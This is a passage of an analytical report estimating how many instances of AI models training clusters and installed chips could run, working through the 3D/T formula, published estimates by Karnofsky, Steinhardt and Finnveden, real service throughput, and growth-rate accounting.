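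An operator can speed up each instance by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. The chips then have to exchange results more often, and beyond a certain number of chips the added communication takes more time than the faster reading saves. Erdil calculates that, for a model with short contexts, running at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as running at the cheapest speed.

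Speed also includes the wait for the first token, which operators can trade against the rate of output. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that made replicas spend more of their time on decode. Total output rose by 141% and the longest gaps between tokens shrank by 97%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

In the growth rate r, c therefore has a definite value only at a stated speed and context length. An operator who slows every instance on the rack from 65 to 35 tokens per second can run 2.3 times as many instances on the same hardware, but total output rises by only 22%. The operator can do this only once, because 35 tokens per second is already the minimum speed that users accept.

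## How many instances a training cluster could run

When a developer finishes training a model, the chips that trained it can run instances of it. How many they can run depends mainly on the number of training tokens and how long the training took, and hardly at all on the model's size.

### The 3D/T formula

A model that uses P weights for each token needs about 2P operations to process one token in a forward pass, or two per weight. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to adjust the weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because the chips calculate gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training therefore takes about 6P operations per token, or 6PD for D tokens.

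If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6PD/T operations per second. Running the model takes 2P operations per token, so the cluster can process

(6PD/T) / 2P = 3D/T

tokens per second. P cancels out because a larger model costs more to run but also needs a larger cluster to finish training in the same time. Put another way, the cluster already processes D/T tokens per second during training, and each of them takes three times as much arithmetic as it would in inference.

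Suppose a developer spends 100 days training a model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a similar duration for GPT-4, 90 to 100 days. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one when running the model, so the same cluster could process about 45 trillion tokens in 100 days. That is about 5.2 million tokens per second, enough to run about 150,000 instances at 35 tokens per second each.

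A model's size has little effect on how many instances its training cluster could run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while the smaller uses 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. If each had taken 100 days to train, the larger model would have needed a cluster 3.9 times as powerful. But that cluster could run about 327,000 instances of the larger model, close to the 317,000 instances of the smaller model that the smaller cluster could run.

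The training time matters much more. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post, estimated that Meta's cluster of 24,000 H100 chips could run more than a million instances of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. It assumed that each chip could produce 2,000 tokens per second and that each instance needed 40, which gives 1.2 million instances. This is eight times the number in the 100-day example, for a model with the same amount of training data. The cluster was very large for a model of that size, and at 40% of peak speed it could have trained the model in about 8 days. With that value of T, the formula gives 68 million tokens per second, compared with the post's 48 million.

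### Published estimates

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations are enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

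Both assumptions came from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the compute needed to train an AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. In one of Cotra's several comparisons between AI and the human brain, the model does about as much computation per "subjective second" as a brain does per second, according to Epoch AI's summary. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, such as three or four words of text. Trends in machine learning then suggest how much training data a model of that size would need.

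The version of this method that requires the least data has a central estimate of about 10³² operations for training. To represent a world in which such AI arrives around 2036, Karnofsky chose a training figure nearer the low end and a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of the operations per second needed for running. With 10³² operations for training and 10¹⁵ per second for running, the same division would give about 3 billion copies.

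The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used a different method in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023). Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and running it takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ per token, so the same amount of compute could process about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt estimated that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute. At that speed, a person would take about 3,400 years to think through 900 billion tokens.

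Steinhardt then projected this number to 2030, when training might take 10²⁸ operations, or 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. The projection used the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a model makes the best use of a given amount of training compute when it has about 20 training tokens per weight. Under this rule, model size and training data should each grow with the square root of compute. The years of work would then increase 180-fold, to 620,000. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training compute, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.

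Because developers might run short of text, Steinhardt reduced the estimate to 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a 50% range from 400,000 to 10 million. His stated adjustment would give about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. If training takes 1.2 years, the cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, derived the formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. He wanted a rough lower bound on how many human-level AIs the world could run, and imagined a training run that used a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year. At the time, those chips could perform about 10²¹ operations per second. Assuming 20 tokens per weight and chips running at 50% of their peak speed, the run could train a model of 11 trillion weights on about 220 trillion tokens. The same chips could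 then process 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second.

These three estimates range from 500,000 to 300 million copies, but the copies run at different speeds. The table converts each estimate to tokens per second and adds the amount of training data it implies.

| Estimate | Training tokens | Training time | Tokens per second on the cluster | Tokens per second per copy | Copies |
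| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | 16,000 trillion | 1 year | 1.5 billion | 4.7 | 300 million |
| Steinhardt | 160 trillion | 1.2 years | 12.5 million | 8.3 | 1.5 million |
| Finnveden | 220 trillion | 1 year | 23 million | 50 | 500,000 |
| 100-day example | 15 trillion | 100 days | 5.2 million | 35 | 150,000 |

(For Karnofsky, the time is the year over which the copies use up the training compute, and the token figures assume 3.5 words per subjective second.)

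Steinhardt's estimate has three times as many copies as Finnveden's but only about half as many total tokens per second, because each copy in Finnveden's estimate writes six times as fast.

Karnofsky's and Finnveden's estimates differ mostly because they assume different amounts of training data. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a model implies that it uses about 11 trillion weights per token, the same as Finnveden's. But Karnofsky's model would train on about 70 times as many tokens, or roughly 1,450 per weight instead of 20. Different assumptions about speed account for the remaining factor of about 10. Steinhardt, who also thought Karnofsky's number was too high, expected about 18 million copies from a training run of 10³⁰ operations.

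Karnofsky's assumption of 10³⁰ training operations now looks high for the first human-level AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a single large data centre campus could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and that 10³⁰ would probably require a network of sites across the United States. Such a large run may be unnecessary. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. Cotra had expected a factor of about 1.3. If human-level AI takes less compute to train, the cluster that trains it will be smaller and run fewer copies.

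More recently, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a developer could use a powerful model's training resources to run "millions of instances" of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. By the formula, a cluster could run one million instances at 35 tokens per second if it could train the model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days, three times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4 was trained on. Amodei also expects the instances to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is at least 83 tokens per second on Steinhardt's measure. To run one million instances at that speed, the cluster would have to be able to train the model on at least 240 trillion tokens in 100 days.

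None of these numbers is a count of human-equivalent workers, even though Karnofsky and Steinhardt base a copy's speed on how fast people read or think. Finnveden expects a model's tokens to be worth much less than human thought at first. If a cluster can process 23 million tokens per second, AI could overtake human researchers in total output while each token is still worth far less than a second of a researcher's time.

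### Testing the formula against a real service

The formula assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic in inference as in training, and that instances write every token the cluster processes. In practice, chips usually do less arithmetic in inference because they wait for data from memory, and much of the work is reading input.

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for one day of its service in February 2025. The service used an average of about 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same peak arithmetic speed. It generated 168 billion tokens that day, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each stream. That works out to about 93,000 instances generating text at any moment, or 51 per chip.

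Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips of this type reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek's models use 37 billion weights per token, so at 25% of peak, one chip could process about 3,300 tokens per second. That is enough for 159 instances at 21 tokens per second, three times the real number.

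Most of the difference came from input. Users sent 608 billion tokens that day, and the service had already stored 342 billion of them from earlier requests. It had to process the other 266 billion, so only 39% of the tokens it processed were output. Each chip processed about 2,800 input and output tokens per second, 83% of what the formula predicts. A similar correction would reduce the 150,000 instances in the 100-day example to about 50,000.

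DeepSeek's service was a favourable case, however, because its output was slow and its average context was only about 5,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports a test with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, in which each user received 50 tokens per second. Each chip processed 982 tokens per second, about 7% of its peak arithmetic speed. Only a ninth of those tokens were output, so each chip could serve about two users. The formula would give 67 users per chip with no input and 25% of peak speed.

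The required speed explains much of this shortfall. The same type of chip reached 2,965 tokens per second when set up for the highest total output. For the newer B300 chip, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 tokens per second when each user receives 50 tokens per second, compared with a maximum of 15,868. An operator who wants fast instances may therefore be able to run only a small fraction of the number that 3D/T suggests, especially on new chips.

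### Long contexts and reinforcement learning

Long contexts reduce the number further. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the arithmetic per token as

2P + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The second term is the cost of attention, which the 3D/T formula leaves out. It is small as long as the context is much shorter than 12 times the width. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so a model of that shape would do as much arithmetic for attention as for its weights at a context of about 147,000 tokens. Coding agents often have contexts of more than 100,000.

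The memory traffic matters more than this extra arithmetic. In the earlier example of Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack, lengthening contexts from 8,000 to 119,000 tokens cut the number of instances by a factor of about 12. Multiplying this factor by the correction for low utilisation would count some of the wait for data twice. Newer designs reduce the problem. At a context of a million tokens, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed.

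Models that reason at length before answering also use more tokens per task. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that if performance comes to require more inference compute, developers will be able to run fewer copies of each new model at once.

If a cluster does pre-training and then reinforcement learning, 3D/T still measures its speed as long as D and T refer to pre-training alone. Including the reinforcement learning time in T would make the estimate too low.

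By contrast, estimates that divide total training compute by the compute needed to run the model, as Karnofsky's does, go up when developers add reinforcement learning. Steinhardt considers a related case in which a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and the developer trains it on about five of them. Each solution used for training then takes as much compute as 8.4 forward passes, with 32/5 for the writing and 2 for the backward pass, compared with 3 for ordinary text.

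Chips also run further below peak speed during reinforcement learning than during pre-training, since much of the work is inference. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% of peak speed in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. A cluster generating attempts at training tasks is already running a large population of instances, so moving it to customers' tasks would change what the instances work on more than how many there are.

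### Research chips outside the final run

A laboratory has more chips than its final training run uses. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs behind released models with all spending on research and development compute, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they accounted for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The estimates for individual models are uncertain, and one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute.

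OpenAI could run about three times as many instances on all its research chips as on its training cluster if a single 100-day run cost 9.6% of the year's budget. Because that figure is a share of a full year's spending, the run would use about 35% of the research chips while it was under way. If the 9.6% covered several runs spread evenly over the year, the factor would be closer to ten.

The fleet also keeps growing after a model is finished. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, the largest in the world in December 2025, could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. If its chips were equally well suited to inference, the data centre could therefore run about 70 times as many instances of GPT-4 as the cluster that trained the model.

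Extra research chips could therefore make up for much of the capacity lost to reading input and low utilisation. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a laboratory might be able to run from several thousand to several hundred thousand instances, depending mostly on their speed and context length.

### A one-time increase

Switching a training cluster to inference raises the population quickly. In the accounting identity, the switch raises the share s, which adds to r only until the whole cluster is running instances.

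Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's chips did inference in 2025. If OpenAI had moved all the others to inference, the number of instances could have risen by a factor of 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, hardware growth would produce the same increase in about seven months.

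If OpenAI made the switch during a year of fourfold growth, the population would multiply by 9.1 that year, and r would be 2.2 per year. The next year, the population would multiply by 4, and r would return to 1.39. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first year would overestimate the population by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 5.2 after two.

The company also could not train a successor on the same chips while they were running instances. Karnofsky expects the larger population to enable further growth by earning money to buy hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on each chip. That could raise r by expanding the hardware stock and improving software efficiency. How long the faster growth lasted would depend on how quickly the hardware stock and software efficiency could increase in response.

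### Growth from one generation to the next

Each new generation of models usually has a larger training cluster, but the number of instances grows more slowly than the cluster does. If C is the training compute and the developer follows the Chinchilla rule, then C = 6PD and D = 20P. Eliminating P gives

D = √(20C/6)

so the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute. With T and the speed of each instance fixed, the number of instances is proportional to D and grows at the same rate. A fivefold rise in compute therefore raises it by √5, or about 2.2.

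The other factor of 2.2 goes into making the model larger, so each instance takes more compute to run. In the identity, g_H for the training cluster is ln 5 = 1.61 per year, g_c is half of that, and r is the remaining 0.80, so the number of instances doubles about every ten months.

The table starts from the 100-day example and assumes that compute grows fivefold each year.

| Year | Training compute, relative to the start | Training tokens | Instances of the newest model on its own cluster | Instances of the original model on the same cluster |
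| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 15 trillion | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 34 trillion | 335,000 | 750,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 trillion | 750,000 | 3.8 million |
| 3 | 125 | 168 trillion | 1.7 million | 19 million |

The number of instances thus grows with the square root of the hardware only if the population always moves to the newest and largest model. If an operator keeps running the original model, the number of instances grows as fast as the hardware.

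Fivefold growth is at the upper end of the recent trend, since Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Fourfold growth would double the number of instances each year. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, though GPT-5 was an exception. A hundredfold increase would mean ten times as many instances.

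The exponent of one half is also uncertain. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) treats the best number of training tokens as a power of compute, with an exponent that researchers have to fit to experiments. Fivefold growth in compute would multiply the number of instances by 1.9 if the exponent were 0.4, and by 2.6 if it were 0.6.

Training data has grown at about the predicted rate over the long run. GPT-3's training compute implies about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion in 2026, which is 110 times as many, or growth of 2.2 times a year. Growth has been slower recently, at about 1.5 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion. The comparison is rough because the models come from three companies.

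Some of the long-run increase came from developers training models on more tokens per weight. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about 670 tokens for each weight it uses to process a token (about 21 if all 1.6 trillion weights are counted), far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20. For the same training compute, this makes the number of instances 5.8 times as high as it would be at the Chinchilla ratio. Like the switch from training to inference, a rise in this ratio adds to growth only while the change is under way.

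A shortage of text could slow the trend. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that developers will run out of natural text around the same time that growth in training compute slows, in 2027–2029. If the amount of training data (D) stopped growing and developers spent all their additional compute on larger models, each new training cluster could run only as many instances of its own model as the previous cluster could run of its model. Synthetic data could keep D growing. Generating it would also take compute, which would make the cluster even larger relative to the compute needed to run one instance.

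## How many instances today's chips could run

A developer can run a model on any suitable chips, not only the ones used to train it. An estimate based on installed chips starts with the total number of tokens they can generate per second. Dividing that total by the speed of one instance gives the number of instances, and dividing it by the output of one person gives the number of human-equivalent workers. Some estimates instead count agents, meaning sessions in which a model works through a task in many steps. These counts can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same chips.

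### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI, published in October 2025, combined two calculations. The first was based on the company's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and gave 10 to 100 trillion. The second was based on usage and gave about 20 trillion. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message, and outside software that calls OpenAI's models might add a quarter to that.

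At 19 trillion tokens a day, the chips would process 220 million per second, enough for about 6.3 million instances writing at 35 tokens per second around the clock. The number of workers depends on what counts as one person's output:

| Basis for one worker | Amount per worker | Workers on OpenAI's inference chips | Workers per instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 13 |
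| GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million | 0.4–4 |
| Computing power of the brain | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 100,000 | 0.02 |

The estimate from human thought assumes that people think at 380 words per minute for eight hours a day. It also treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, which is often wrong. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would.

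METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. This is a better basis for counting workers because it compares finished work, but it covers only software tasks that the model can do.

The brain-based estimate is so low because GPT-5 does far less arithmetic than the brain is assumed to do. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 needs about 1 to 5 trillion operations per second to write at the speed of human thought, a few hundred to a thousand times less than the 10¹⁵ assumed for the brain. The 100,000 workers would also work day and night, so they could fill about 300,000 eight-hour shifts a day. The brain's computing power isn't known precisely, and it is a poor guide to how many tasks today's models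 can finish.

Epoch AI combined the first two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day, near the middle of the range from METR's tasks. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees, and the leading AI laboratories together have perhaps 10,000.

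In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed reached a similar result from prices. The blogger calculated that models in METR's study did about 13 hours of human work for $80, or about $6 per hour. Renting an H100 cost about twice that per hour, so one H100 could do two hours of expert work every hour. By that measure, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at once, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

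Those 8 million, however, run 24 hours a day, so each H100 does the work of six people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI's median implies 15 people per H100-equivalent. A factor of 2.5 is close agreement for estimates this rough, but both rely on METR's tasks, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

The number of people an instance can match also depends on the type of work, so a single conversion from instances to workers would be wrong for most jobs. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world total at only 6.8 million "digital employees", but estimates that they could match 68 to 680 million people at writing code and documents. On tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software, the digital employees would be no faster than people, because they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

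OpenAI's numbers are also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If that growth continued and nothing else changed, the median of 7 million workers in October 2025 would have become 28 million a year later.

### Blackwell chips worldwide

In May 2026 Epoch AI extended its calculation for one rack running Kimi K2.6 to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. There were 3.4 million of them, enough for 48,000 racks, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Dividing their output by the minimum speed of 35 tokens per second gives the largest number of instances they could run:

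| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The chips, the model and the minimum speed are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from context length. On one GB200 rack, the arithmetic for reading 8,000 tokens takes about 0.7 ms for the model's weights and 0.3 ms for attention. With 128,000 tokens, the weights take 16 times as long, or 11 ms. Attention grows with the square of the input's length, so it takes 256 times as long, or about 77 ms. The rack does almost 90 times as much arithmetic on the input to produce the same 1,000 tokens of output.

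Total capacity falls by less, a factor of 40, because reading the input is only part of the work when contexts are short.

The estimate in the bottom row is too low for coding agents, because they reuse nearly all of their stored context. The earlier estimate for these agents was about 860 instances per rack, with contexts of 119,000 tokens. The GB300 racks have the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 racks, so 48,000 racks could run about 41 million instances.

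The number of agents could be larger or smaller than that, depending on what counts as an agent. The racks have enough memory for about 185 million contexts of this length. If every agent kept its context in chip memory while waiting for tools and people, and was active 5.6% of the time like the Microsoft research agent described earlier, there would be 185 million agents but only about 10 million instances running at any one time.

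Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions, which have long contexts, have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate the traffic of production systems. The 570 million in the top row is therefore a poor guide to how many agents the chips could run, though it may be reasonable for short conversations.

Actual use was well below the maximum for short contexts. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, most of them probably input. With 8 input tokens for each output token, providers would be writing about 570 million tokens per second, as much as 16 million instances each writing 35 tokens per second. With 25 input tokens for each output token, they would be writing as much as about 6 million instances. These figures cover models of all sizes, many smaller than Kimi K2.6, so they do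 not show what share of the hardware was in use.

These counts are for the end of 2025, and a count for today would be higher. If inference capacity keeps growing about 3.4 times a year, the range of 14 million to 570 million will rise to about 49 million to 1.9 billion by the end of 2026, and the 41 million agents with stored contexts will rise to about 140 million. Including other makers' chips and older generations would raise all of these numbers, but probably by less than those chips' share of computing capacity suggests, because many older chips are less efficient at inference.

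### Agents on chips shipped through 2027

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI published a report by Jason Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which starts from memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. As Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain, the method has two steps:

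1. Take the projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they could supply.
2. Multiply that by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once.

An agent in this estimate is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. It is therefore close to an instance, but different from a session that spends most of its time waiting.

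Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that today's chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using the leading models. The range is 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The estimate is 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, and Stewart treats this as the upper bound.

So one instance of Claude Fable 5 uses about as much hardware as 30 to 60 instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of the difference is probably because V4 Pro is designed to store far less data per token of context than its predecessor. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so it is hard to tell how much of the rest comes from size and how much from design.

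The Blackwell estimate makes the figure of 1.9 billion plausible. If the 41 million instances of Kimi K2.6 grew by a factor of 3.4 each year, there would be about 470 million by the end of 2027. That is a quarter of 1.9 billion, but the Blackwell estimate starts from less than half of the world's chips and uses a model that needs more memory for its context.

Li and Bye also convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours of a full-time employee. The leading models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees, and DeepSeek V4 Pro as many as 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

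These figures count hours worked rather than output, so an agent counts as 4.2 employees whether it writes ten times as fast as a person or fails at everything it tries. The October 2025 estimate of 7 million workers measured output. The 20- to 100-fold difference between the two shouldn't be read as growth in the AI workforce, because most of it comes from counting the whole world instead of one company, adding two years of chips, and changing the unit.

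The estimate of 30 to 170 million is also a ceiling in several ways. Manufacturers have yet to make many of the chips, and delays in building data centres could leave some of them idle. The estimate also assigns all the chips to running agents and none to training. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which would be enough to run 6 to 34 million agents. They think the main uncertainty is whether there is enough work for more.

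The largest single projects so far use a tiny part of this capacity. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Together the agents ran for 880,000 hours, the equivalent of about 440 years of full-time work. If each agent had needed no more hardware than an instance of Kimi K2.6 with a long context, 12 racks could have run them all. OpenAI's model probably needed more, but even with a hundred times the hardware per agent, the project would have used only about 1,200 racks for less than four days.

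More agents do not necessarily bring proportionally more capability. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. In the Navier–Stokes result, 10,000 agents solved a very hard problem, but the result does not show how many of them were needed.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6% of its computing power.

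Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by then. In this forecast, the leading company uses an average of 15 million in the last quarter of 2027, and 6% of that is about 1 million. Most of these are the company's own inference chips, which have twice the memory bandwidth of an H100 for the same arithmetic speed. Dean also assumes that better algorithms shrink the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027.

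The more detailed part of the forecast gives a lower number, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. That is 258 million tokens per second in total. A million copies at the stated 500 words per second would write about 670 million, so the detailed calculation supports only about 40% of the headline figure. (The 430 tokens per second do match the "50 times", if people think at 380 words per minute.)

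The company could run many more copies if it slowed them down. For a model of 10 trillion weights, Dean calculates that 1,000 of the new chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. At the faster speed, the chips would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

The company could also assign more than 6% of its chips to running these copies, but Dean expects it not to, because AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, which take up 35% of the total. A larger share for running copies would leave the researchers too little hardware to test their ideas on. If Dean is right, the population would be well below what the company's chips could support, and the immediate reason would be how the company divides its chips, rather than copying speed or the total number of chips.

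So far, hardware has grown faster than Dean assumed. Dean forecast that the world's stock would grow from 8.5 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2025, a factor of 2.1, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. The forecast for the number of copies is much more speculative because it depends on AI companies automating both research and chip design within 2027, which Dean takes from the scenario instead of deriving from hardware trends.

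### Why a wrong count can give the right growth rate

Estimates of N vary by factors of hundreds, but the accounting identity implies that being off by a constant factor does not affect r. If an estimate is always k times the true number, its logarithm differs from the true number's by the constant ln k, so both logarithms rise at the same rate r.

The estimates for OpenAI illustrate this. If the company's inference hardware grows fourfold in a year and each method keeps its assumptions, all the estimates grow at the same rate:

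| Method | October 2025 | One year later | r per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of the brain | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.39 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 7 million | 28 million | 1.39 |
| Speed of human thought | 80 million | 320 million | 1.39 |

Epoch AI found much the same for the Blackwell chips. Capacity is 40 times lower for long contexts than for short ones, but Epoch AI projects that both will grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year, which gives an r of 1.22.

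An error in the level still matters to anyone who wants to know when the population will reach a certain size. The date is off by

Δt = ln k / r

At fourfold growth a year, the 800-fold gap between the lowest and highest rows equals 4.8 years of growth. At 3.4-fold growth a year, the 40-fold gap between short and long contexts equals 3 years. Because growth is exponential, even estimates of the population that differ this much disagree by only a few years about when it will reach a given size.

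The growth rate comes out wrong when k changes. Then the estimated rate is

r_estimated = r + (dk/dt)/k

so any steady drift in the error adds to r or subtracts from it. One likely source of drift is the choice of hardware measure. A forecaster who multiplied computing speed by a fixed number of agents per H100-equivalent would miss the faster growth in capacity for running agents that Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured. If that gap, 4.6 times a year against 2.6, persisted, the count would be 5.5 times too low after three years, even if it had been exactly right at the start.

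Assuming a constant context length could cause a larger error in the opposite direction. Moving from contexts of 8,000 tokens to 119,000 raises the hardware needed per instance about 12-fold. If the average context grew that much over two years, the hardware needed per instance would grow at ln 12 / 2, or 1.24 per year, about as fast as the hardware stock at 1.22. The number of instances the chips could run would then stay flat for two years while the hardware stock grew more than 11-fold. The shift to agents makes some slowdown of this kind likely, although it would end once contexts stopped growing.

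Changes in speed have a similar effect. In Dean's detailed forecast, the number of copies grows from 300,000 to 600,000 between the first and last quarters of 2027, an r of 0.92 per year. But each copy also speeds up from 230 to 430 tokens per second, so total text output grows at an r of 1.76 per year.

The number of human-equivalent workers can grow at a different rate from the number of instances, because a better model may need fewer tokens for the same task. caseymilkweed expects the number of workers, rather than instances, to rise tenfold a year (an r of 2.30) if the cost of inference keeps falling tenfold a year.

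Random errors also matter less over longer periods. If two estimates of N could each be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, their ratio could be off by a factor of 4. The resulting error in r is up to 1.39 if the estimates are one year apart, which is more than the growth rate of the world's chips, but at most 0.28 if they are five years apart. A long series of chip shipments, counted the same way throughout, is therefore a better basis for r than two separate estimates of the number of agents.

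## How fast chips, memory and data centres are growing

Estimates of the hardware stock rely mainly on chip sales. A sale comes in the middle of a process that begins with a silicon wafer and ends when a server has power and can run a model.

### From the wafer to the data centre

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI processors. A wafer spends several months in its factories while machines build up the circuits layer by layer. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. In a step called advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Other companies then combine the packaged chips with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling to build servers and racks.

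While the chips are being made, someone has to find a site for the data centre, get permits, construct the building and secure an electricity supply. The total wait depends on whichever of these tasks takes longest, including chip production.

Installing AI servers is usually quick. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI servers, needed about three months to get them from delivery to paid use, and only weeks by the end of that year. Adding electricity supply can take much longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could add large amounts of gas or solar power three to five years after deciding to. The most recent power stations above 3 gigawatts (GW) had taken about five years to build. If those times still hold, new power plants for a data centre that opens in 2028 depend mostly on decisions made between 2023 and 2025.

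According to the same projection, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2024. Memory was still scarce in 2026, so Li's estimate of the number of agents starts from memory shipments.

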